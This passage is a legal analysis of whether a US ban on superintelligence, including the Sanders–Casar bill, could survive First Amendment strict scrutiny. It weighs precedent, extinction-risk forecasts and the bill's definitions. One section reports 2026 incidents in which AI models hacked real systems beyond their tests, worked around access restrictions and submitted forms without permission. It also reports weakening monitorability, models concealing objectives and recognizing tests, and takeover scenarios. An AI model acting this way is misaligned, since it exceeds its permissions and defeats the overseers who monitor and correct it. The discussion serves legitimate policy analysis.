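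To satisfy strict scrutiny, the state had to show that less restrictive measures could not achieve its aim. If it let people use salons with masks and distancing, it had to prove that prayer at home was more dangerous even with the same precautions. Otherwise, the majority wrote, "precautions that suffice for other activities suffice for religious exercise too". The appeals court had doubted that such precautions would carry over easily to private homes, but the majority wanted the state to explain why they would not.

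Justice Kagan's dissent answers that demand well. California's health experts had testified, without contradiction, that people talk for longer at social gatherings than in shops, that homes are smaller and worse ventilated, and that guests are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance. She thought the obvious comparison was with secular gatherings in homes, which the state limited in the same way, and that the majority had ignored the evidence in a case about risk. If she was right, a government can lose even when its expert evidence is unchallenged, if a majority of the justices think it has been too lenient with something else.

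### How far the worship cases apply to speech

These cases concerned the free exercise of religion, which the First Amendment protects separately from speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny* explains that courts apply the test in both areas, but for different reasons. In religion cases, they apply it to laws that are not neutral toward religion, and in speech cases, usually to laws that regulate speech based on its content. *Tandon*'s rule that a single favorable exemption can trigger strict scrutiny therefore doesn't apply directly to speech cases. For example, exempting weather forecasting from a cap on computing power would not make the cap content-based.

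Once strict scrutiny applies, more of the reasoning in the worship cases carries over to speech cases. Speech law already required the government to show that milder measures would not work, and Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Cuomo* listed free speech among the rights that judges must protect even in a crisis. In Winkler's census, laws survived about as often in speech cases as in constitutional religious liberty cases.

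The worship cases' demand for equal treatment is harder to apply to speech. Unequal treatment was the main wrong in those cases, and a state could correct it by being stricter with everyone else. Kavanaugh wrote in the first *South Bay* case that California could impose reasonable caps "across the board". A government could not rescue a ban on AI research papers by banning papers on other subjects too. Speech law also gives legislatures some freedom to begin with the most pressing part of a problem, as the Court said in *Williams-Yulee*. A judge in a speech case would therefore treat a danger the law leaves out mainly as a sign that the law is underinclusive, not as a wrong in itself.

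The Court also issued the worship rulings as emergency orders, without oral argument. Kavanaugh noted that *Cuomo* was not a final decision on the merits. A court holding a full trial about AI could give these rulings less weight than *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*, a speech case in which the Court examined a milder measure in much more detail.

### The filters that stopped a criminal law

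In 1997, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's first attempt to keep children away from sexual material online. Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. Under the new law, anyone who knowingly posted material "harmful to minors" for commercial purposes could face six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. A defendant could avoid conviction by proving that the site had screened out children, for example by asking for a credit card.

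In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court voted 5–4 to uphold an order blocking the law. As an alternative, the challengers had proposed encouraging parents to install software that filters out pornography. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, called filters less restrictive because they limit speech at the receiving end, where a child might be watching, and not at the source. With filters, adults could read what they liked without identifying themselves, and nobody would risk prison for posting it.

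Filters might also work better. One witness estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, beyond the reach of American prosecutors, but a filter could block a page from any country. Some children also had their own credit cards and could pass a credit card check. A commission that Congress set up to study the problem scored the effectiveness of filters at 7.4 on a server and 6.5 on a family's own computer, compared with 5.5 for credit card checks and 5.9 for other adult ID checks.

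Kennedy admitted that filters let some pornography through and block some harmless pages. But the government had to prove that filters were less effective than the law, and it had offered no evidence of how often they failed. The government, not the challengers, bore this burden even at the preliminary stage, so a government defending an AI ban would need to be ready within weeks of the first lawsuit to show that milder measures would be less effective.

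Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that filters were already on sale when Congress acted, but children were still seeing pornography. He thought the Court should ask what the law added to the filters people already had. He said filters cost about $40, depended on parents who might not be at home, and could not tell an obscene picture from the Venus de Milo. Kennedy replied that almost any restriction could pass Breyer's test, since most add something.

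The disagreement would matter for AI. If developers already tested their models voluntarily and dangerous ones still passed, Breyer would credit a ban with whatever extra safety it provided, while Kennedy would ask whether Congress could achieve as much by strengthening the tests.

Kennedy left the government a chance to prove its case at trial, partly because the evidence about the internet was more than five years old. The government lost again in the lower courts, and in 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear a final appeal. The law never took effect.

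### What Paxton left of the ruling

In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law under intermediate scrutiny in *Paxton*, although the law resembled the one in *Ashcroft*. Justice Thomas, who had joined Kennedy's opinion in *Ashcroft* in 2004, reasoned that adults have no right to avoid proving their age, so the Texas law burdened their speech only incidentally. He described the earlier law as a ban because even a site that checked ages might have had to defend itself at a criminal trial. He also stressed that the Court in *Ashcroft* had reviewed only a preliminary order, based on an outdated record.

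Under the milder test of intermediate scrutiny, Texas could win even if filters were equally or more effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). The report adds that a broad reading of the decision would extend that test to other laws that mainly target unprotected speech, such as fraud, and burden protected speech only incidentally.

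Eidelman (2025), a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union who represented the losing side in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, thinks the ruling covers only sexual material that is obscene for minors. She also finds some comfort in the Court's insistence that strict scrutiny is extremely strict. The text supports at least the second point, because Thomas did not overrule *Ashcroft* or relax the burden of proof it imposes where strict scrutiny applies. Even the broad reading would do little to support a ban on AI research papers, because scientific papers don't belong to any traditional category of unprotected speech.

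### What a court would ask about any ban

A court applying these cases would ask which comparable dangers the government had not restricted. The answer depends partly on how Congress describes its aim. If the stated aim were only to prevent human extinction, a developer could ask why Congress still allowed research that makes viruses more contagious. If the aim were to prevent people from losing control of AI, the developer would have to find AI work that posed the same risk and remained legal. A military exemption would be an obvious example, since a system that escaped from a military data center would be no safer than one that escaped from a company's.

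The court would also ask which milder measures the government had tried. *Ashcroft* does not strictly require the government to try them first, but in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a 35-foot protest-free zone around Massachusetts abortion clinics partly because the state had not seriously tried the less intrusive tools it already had. The Court reached that result under intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. Congress would therefore have a stronger case for a ban if it had first tried safety tests or licenses, as the TikTok case also suggests. If Congress argued that waiting for these measures to fail was too dangerous, it would still need evidence of smaller failures, such as a dangerous model that had passed its tests.

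That evidence would have to compare the ban with the alternative. Proof that safety tests miss some dangers would not be enough, because a ban has gaps too, including developers in other countries. A challenger would quote Kennedy's remark that websites could move overseas, but his argument worked because filters also blocked foreign pages. Mandatory testing in the United States would restrain a foreign laboratory no more than a ban would. The evidence would also go out of date much faster than it did in 2004, so either side could ask to reopen the record if a new safety method or danger appeared during the case.

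A developer might propose that the government fund research into controlling superintelligence instead of banning it. Breyer objected in *Ashcroft* that the Constitution cannot require the government to disprove "magic solutions", meaning vague proposals that would solve any problem if they worked. Kennedy counted government help in developing better filters as part of the alternative, but people could already buy filters, and a commission had rated them. If nobody has yet found a reliable way to control superintelligence, research to find one is not an available alternative as filters were.

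## The evidence on AI extinction as a court would see it

The government lost the pandemic and internet filter cases even though nobody questioned its aim. Nobody would question the aim of an AI ban either, but unlike New York in 2020, the government would have no deaths to point to. It would have to rely on expert opinion and a short record of AI systems misbehaving.

A judge would probably separate three claims: that human extinction would be terrible, that advanced AI may cause it, and that this particular law would make it less likely. No developer will contest the first, but experts dispute the second. Nearly all the public evidence concerns whether AI may cause extinction, and a careless lawyer could easily treat it as proof that the law would reduce the risk.

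### What the experts believe

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement would show a judge that the fear is not fringe and that people who profit from AI share it. But it gives no probability and recommends no law, and a challenger would point out that several signers kept building AI.

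*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

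Cross-examination would weaken those figures. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. The median also rose to 10% among respondents whose question specified human failure to control AI as the cause, even though one cause of a disaster cannot be more likely than all its causes together. The survey is good evidence that many researchers are worried but weak evidence for any particular probability.

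The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more careful method in a 2022 tournament. Experts on catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting shorter-term events, debated their estimates over several months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

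A challenger would argue that the superforecasters are more credible because they have a track record. The government would reply that they badly underestimated AI, giving it only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts also underestimated AI, putting the chance at 8.6%. In a later review, the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on such short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so a judge could not easily use these results to decide which group to trust about extinction.

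The newest estimates are much higher, but they come from individuals. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton's message in Toronto was equally bleak.

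A challenger would begin by pointing out that Christiano's figures are for an AI takeover, which he defines as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people cannot stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he allows that humanity might survive, so the figure for extinction would be lower. He also stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

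Christiano's immediate proposal is that developers stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. A developer challenging a ban could also present this as a less restrictive alternative, although Christiano told his Toronto audience that he hoped governments would slow AI development sharply.

Developers' own statements could hurt their case more than any outside expert's testimony, because courts generally allow a party's statements as evidence against it. In the prospectus for its share sale, published in October 2026, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing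 their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned with human intentions "may decline".

If Anthropic challenged a ban, it would have to explain why it had told investors this. It could answer that companies list remote dangers in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot sue them for staying silent, and that "could" indicates little about probability. The government would then cite the estimate of 10% to 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but when Amodei gave the range in a 2023 interview, he was talking about any civilization-scale catastrophe, including one caused by people misusing AI.

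A judge looking for a neutral source might turn to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment supported by about 30 governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, in January 2025, found broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control. It also found that experts disagreed about the next several years, with some considering loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely. The second edition, in February 2026, still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but noted that they were getting better at working autonomously. The report would persuade a judge that the risk is a serious scientific question, but the expert disagreement it documents counts against the government under *Brown*.

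### What AI systems have done

Until recently, the government could have added little to these opinions except laboratory experiments. In 2026, developers and testers disclosed cases in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had affected real people without permission.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

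In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was later found in relevant transcripts that this search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

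Each side could draw a misleading statistic from this evidence. The government could say that a leading model broke the rules in 21% of runs, and the challenger could say that Anthropic found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts. The British runs gave an open internet connection, and a reason to use it, to a model skilled at hacking. Anthropic's search was deliberately broad and included many records unrelated to hacking. It also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, so the result depends partly on how well one AI model detects misconduct by another. Neither figure is an estimate of how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary use, let alone of the chance of extinction.

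Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

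These incidents prove that capable models sometimes exceed the limits set for them and that developers do not always notice promptly. They are weaker evidence that AI systems have dangerous aims of their own. A model that breaks into a real network after testers tell it everything is simulated may simply be doing the task it was given.

The evidence on monitoring may matter more, because a developer is likely to propose monitoring as an alternative to a ban. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to block harmful steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This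 would help the government argue that monitoring will not work as well as a ban. The developer could answer that a law requiring companies to keep their models easy to monitor would address the problem more directly.

### From break-ins to extinction

Both sides would use Anthropic's risk rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The developer would stress "low", while the government would stress that Anthropic had raised its rating because the hacking incidents had made the company less certain.

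Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument for such a rating into separate claims. It says, for example, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely to have gone undetected. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong. Dangerous capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

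A judge should give the rating some weight as evidence about the models it covers, allowing for the company's interest in selling them. It is weak evidence about the risk from superintelligence, which a ban would be meant to prevent. A far more capable successor could pose a high risk even if the current model's rating is low, and the company itself warns that the change could be sudden.

The gap between the incidents and extinction is a more serious problem for the government. To cause extinction, a system would have to pursue a harmful course for a long time, defeat the people trying to stop it and find a way to kill about eight billion people. The incidents are evidence only about the beginning of that sequence. In *Brown*, researchers could at least measure aggression in children, even if the effects were tiny. Here the government would have to infer the final steps from the expected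 capabilities of a system that does not exist.

Barthold goes further and calls the alarm a cultural panic, the latest of many about new communications technologies. The comparison is a useful warning, since six respected professional bodies once endorsed claims about media violence that the Supreme Court found badly supported. But earlier panics were mostly about how books, films or games would affect their audiences, while the fear of extinction is about what AI systems may do themselves. Some of the people who build these systems share that fear.

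### Kogan's objection and the missing proof

Kogan (2025) makes the fullest attempt to turn the gap into a constitutional argument, in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*. Kogan argues that the outputs of sophisticated AI systems are protected speech in many important cases, so regulators can do very little about the threat of extinction, and that such systems are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify setting the Constitution aside. Kogan sees this constraint on regulators as a benefit, because the First Amendment limits unnecessary rules aimed at "speculative risks" and so helps the country gain from the technology.

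"Speculative" can mean improbable or unsupported by good evidence, and each meaning calls for a different answer. Kogan published the argument in March 2025, before the incidents of 2026. The government now has better evidence that developers can lose track of what their models are doing, but its evidence for the final steps to extinction has improved much less. Kogan's premise also concerns what AI systems say, so the argument fits rules about a chatbot's answers better than it fits a limit on computing power.

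Defenders of a ban could reply that no one can prove extinction in advance. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, and Congress reformed financial regulation after the crash of 2008. Mark and Scher argue that if AI surpassed human intelligence and people lost control of it, a response after the event might come too late. A court that required the harm to happen first would rule out any law to prevent it.

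The reply has some legal support, because the Supreme Court accepted a prediction in *Holder*. But the reply explains only why the government lacks one kind of proof, and someone who predicted that a physics experiment would destroy the Earth could give the same reply. Judges would still need a way to decide how much evidence is enough when the harm would be enormous and its probability is uncertain.

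### Learned Hand's formula

Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, proposed the best-known answer. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended before it broke loose and sank. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if he skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. If an attendant costs $100 and prevents a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 loss, the owner should hire the attendant, because the expected loss is $500.

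Three years later, Hand applied similar reasoning to speech when 11 leaders of the Communist Party appealed their convictions for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Under the existing test, the government could punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Dennis v. United States*, Hand asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy "must wait" before acting. He concluded that judges should discount the gravity of the evil by its improbability, then ask whether the result justifies restricting speech as much as is "necessary to avoid the danger".

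Teaching notes on *Dennis v. United States*, drawing on the work of Hand's biographer Gerald Gunther, suggest that Hand still privately preferred the more protective approach he had taken in an earlier case, *Masses*. On this account, he proposed his formula because he thought Supreme Court precedent bound him.

Four Supreme Court justices then adopted the formula in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Vinson wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He added that if the ingredients of a reaction are present, the government does not have to wait for the catalyst. Both remarks would appeal to a lawyer defending an AI ban.

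The facts of *Dennis* would help the lawyer less. After a nine-month trial with a 16,000-page record, a jury had found that the defendants intended to overthrow the government as soon as circumstances allowed. AI developers do not intend to cause extinction. Vinson also said that even a doomed attempt at revolution does enough damage for Congress to prevent it, and he rejected "success or probability of success" as the criterion. An unsuccessful attempt to build superintelligence might harm nobody, so a court considering an AI ban would have to estimate the probability that Vinson set aside. Teaching American History's *Dennis v. United States* calls the phrase about improbability "puzzling", and Vinson's use of it does little to clarify it.

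Two other justices warned about the kind of judgment the formula requires. Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but thought courts were unfit to assess the danger of a communist revolution, since world events baffled even experienced diplomats. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, complained that the record contained no evidence that American Communists were strong enough to be a threat. Vinson's four-justice plurality had accepted that there was a grave danger with little inquiry into how likely it was. An AI developer would warn a judge against making the same mistake.

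Courts no longer use the formula to decide when they may punish political advocacy, because *Brandenburg* set a stricter test in 1969. But the Supreme Court returned to it in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). After six people were murdered in a town of 850, a trial judge barred reporters from publishing a suspect's confession, to protect the jury from bias. Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted Hand, then asked how much publicity there would be, whether milder measures would protect the trial, and whether the order would work. The Court struck the order down. Burger called the judge's view of how publicity would affect future jurors speculative, since it depended on "factors unknown and unknowable", and doubted that a ban on news reports could stop rumors in such a small town.

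Two years later, in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Court said judges must examine for themselves how imminent and how large a danger is, rather than simply accept a legislature's assessment. Courts applying the modern version of the formula therefore need much more evidence than Vinson did. The formula is not formally part of strict scrutiny, but a judge using the balancing version of that test that Fallon describes would be doing something very similar.

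### A low estimate and a high one

Vinson said the test was "not a neat, mathematical formulary", but putting numbers into it shows what the parties would argue about. The table uses the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% as the low figure and Christiano's 10% as the high one. Christiano's figure is for an AI takeover, and counting every takeover as extinction overstates his estimate. The table also does not adjust for the fact that his figure covers one year while the other runs to 2100. The world population is rounded to eight billion, and the assumption that a ban would remove a tenth of the risk is invented.

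| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 0.38% | 10% |
| Average number of deaths | 30 million | 800 million |
| Average deaths prevented if a ban removes a tenth of the risk | 3 million | 80 million |
| Average deaths prevented if a ban removes none of it | 0 | 0 |

Even the low estimate implies a harm far larger than any in the cases discussed so far. The government could therefore argue that it does not matter which forecaster is right. If a ban's only drawback were that some companies could not train some models, saving three million lives would justify it.

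But a ban could also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Suppose that advanced AI would lead to advances that prevented 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that a ban delayed them by five years. The delay would result in three million additional deaths, which equals the ban's benefit under the low estimate. These figures are also invented, but a developer could defend them about as well as the government could defend the assumption that a ban removes a tenth of the risk. Under the high estimate, the ban's benefit would still be far greater than the harm from the delay.

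The calculation leaves out the loss of free speech, which can't be converted into a number of lives, so judges have good reason not to apply it literally. But it does show that the disagreement between forecasters matters less when a ban would do little harm, and that the ban's effect on the risk matters as much as the risk itself. A ban that drove development to less careful companies abroad could increase the number of deaths.

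### Why a tiny probability cannot be enough

The most common objection to weighing expected deaths in this way is that it would justify almost any restriction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh the inconvenience of many restrictions. If a court also counted everyone who might be born in the future, the number would have no obvious limit. Officials could then ban virus research or a physics textbook by describing how it might lead to human extinction.

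A developer could also tell an unlikely story, arguing that superintelligence might be the only thing able to stop some future plague or asteroid, so banning it would create its own tiny chance of extinction. If judges accept any possibility that nobody can rule out, they have no principled way to choose between opposite predictions.

A court could avoid this by requiring evidence for the probability before multiplying it by the size of the harm. Astronomers can estimate the very small chance of a large asteroid impact from craters and counts of asteroids, so a law meant to prevent one would start from a measured risk. The court would not accept a probability based only on the fact that no one has ruled the harm out.

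A court might also set a minimum probability. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a case about workers' exposure to benzene, four justices said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of water was plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. They were interpreting a workplace safety statute, so their figures would not bind a court in a First Amendment case. But even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about one in 260, is well above one in a thousand. If a judge accepted that estimate as evidence, the objection that the risk is too small would not decide the case. The developer would have to argue that no estimate of the probability of an unprecedented event counts as evidence.

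### An interest that a court can measure

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) poses a more recent obstacle. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to the use of race in university admissions and held it unlawful. The universities' stated goals included training future leaders and preparing students for a diverse society. Chief Justice Roberts called these goals commendable but "not sufficiently coherent for purposes of strict scrutiny", because a court could not measure them and so could not tell whether the universities had reached them or when racial preferences should end. He contrasted them with preventing violence in a prison, where a judge can ask whether a temporary measure will keep people from being hurt.

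Extinction is a much clearer concept than leadership, but progress toward preventing it is hard to measure. People would still be alive whether a ban had worked or had never been necessary, and a judge could not tell which was true from anything observed in an ordinary year.

The end point is just as hard to define. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends an international halt to the most advanced AI development until researchers have "justified confidence" that it can resume safely, and says reaching that point could take decades. Roberts's questions would apply here too. Whose confidence would count, and how would a court know it was justified?

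Congress could describe its aim in terms that researchers can test. For example, it could seek to prevent the training of systems that escape their monitors, and end the ban when new models pass specified tests. The UK institute's work suggests that researchers can at least track such properties over time. But stopping models from evading a monitor is less obviously compelling than saving humanity, so the government would still have to prove that doing the first helps achieve the second. It would also have to address the risk that a model recognizes a test and behaves well only during the test.

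It is unclear how far this demand extends beyond race cases. In *Williams-Yulee*, an earlier speech case, the Court accepted an interest that was hard to document, and Roberts wrote that opinion too. A judge who wanted to uphold an AI ban could follow that case. Congress would be unwise to rely on a judge doing so when it could write a measurable standard into the law.

### Whether the law lowers the risk

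The third claim needs its own evidence, and the government's best witnesses on the danger may have little to offer on the remedy. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and believe it would probably lead to extinction. They rate that risk as low under an international halt and high if private companies continue much as they do now. But these ratings are their own judgments, and the low one is for a halt that many countries enforce together, so it does not show that an American ban would reduce the risk while development continued elsewhere.

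Barnett and Scher also list about 400 open research questions, including how governments could verify that nobody was secretly breaking the rules. A developer's lawyer would cite the list as evidence that even supporters of a halt do not know how to make one work. Christiano's views would present a similar problem. He thinks slowing down would help, but Wells quotes him as saying that even if governments slow development sharply, "the risk remains exceptionally high".

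The government could reply that a law need not remove a danger entirely. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed a state to sue over greenhouse gases from new cars, although regulating American cars could only slow global warming. The majority reasoned that the risk of catastrophe was real, even if remote, and that regulation would reduce it. But that reasoning addressed only whether the state could sue. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that the reduction was large enough to justify the restriction and that a milder law could not achieve it.

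Expert witnesses could compare the ban with the developer's proposed alternative more directly than the existing surveys do. A judge would want each witness to estimate the risk under both and explain the difference. A witness who puts the chance of extinction at 20% in both cases would help the government prove that AI is dangerous, but would also help the developer defeat the law by showing that the alternative works as well as the ban.

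## A ban on training: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act put through the test

Whether a ban lowers the risk, and whether a milder law would work as well, depends on what the ban says. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban on systems with certain warning signs, and a temporary pause on advanced AI. A court could judge these separately, and the ban on superintelligence would be the easiest to defend.

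### What the bill forbids

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), its central provision forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, defined as any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

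Sanders and Casar tightened the bill's wording before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released with the announcement, described a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill dropped "match", which matters because a developer could argue that models already on sale match an ordinary person across such a range. But "human performance" could still mean that of an average adult, a leading expert or a whole research team, and the choice could decide whether a given model is legal.

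The bill also bans less capable systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that the bill lists six of these traits. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the ban on deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

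The pause would apply to work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

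The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the bans or tried to get around them could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

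The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republican votes.

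### Traits that existing models already have

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use, and cites the sponsors themselves. In their September press release, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research. People could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate it.

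The sponsors could reply that they meant to cover these systems because they are the dangerous ones. That position would be consistent, but the government would then have to justify taking away models that people use to write software, translate documents and draft novels, rather than defend a ban on a future machine that might kill everyone.

Some of the other traits are even broader. A model that bluffs at poker or plays the murderer in a detective game deceives a human, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. The trait about weapons depends on what information a model can convey, which is a challenger's best argument that the law is content-based. Because the bill forbids possession, it could also apply to a student who has downloaded a model to a laptop but never trained one.

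The recklessness standard makes this breadth more serious. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial risk, and anyone who follows AI news knows that models sometimes deceive their testers. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that recklessness was enough to punish someone for threats. But threats are unprotected speech, and the Court required at least recklessness partly so that fear of prosecution would not silence people who had done nothing wrong.

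The government would defend the list of traits as a safety margin, arguing that developers cannot tell exactly when a system will become superintelligent, so the law has to stop them earlier. The Court has been wary of such margins. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), it struck down a cap on a donor's total campaign contributions, which Congress had added to its limits on donations to each candidate. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for four justices, called this a "prophylaxis-upon-prophylaxis approach" and said it required the Court to examine the law's fit with particular care.

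A margin is easier to justify for superintelligence than for campaign money, since Congress can investigate a corrupt donation afterwards. But the government would have to say how wide the margin is, and the words "could lead to" set no limit, because almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence eventually. If judges read the six traits as the complete list, the ban at least has limits. If they read them as examples, developers could not know what was legal, and the law might also be void for vagueness, the flaw that Justice Alito found in California's video game law.

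### Defining a danger before it happens

Any drafter of an AI ban will find it difficult to define what is banned. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer's essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes proposals to ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) The lawyer argues that a ban defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the outcome has occurred, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

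The lawyer would copy nuclear agreements, which use measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile's capacity to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. An AI law might set similar thresholds for a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. The comparison is looser than the essay suggests. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, but a country may lawfully hold more under inspection. The figure also rests on well-understood physics, whereas nobody knows how much skill at deception makes an AI system uncontrollable.

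The Sanders–Casar bill partly avoids the lawyer's objection. Its second definition covers the ability to destroy humanity, which a system could have without using it. But nobody can test for that ability directly, so an inspector would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as those on the list of traits. The bill identifies suitable things to measure but apparently sets no limits for them, like a missile agreement that bans "long range" missiles without giving a distance.

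A vague definition does less harm in a law with milder consequences. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, also uses the term superintelligence. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes systems that could work for long stretches without human help, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps alter themselves to escape human control. That is hardly more precise, but Hawley's bill uses the concept to set what officials study, so a developer who misreads it would not go to prison for building the wrong model.

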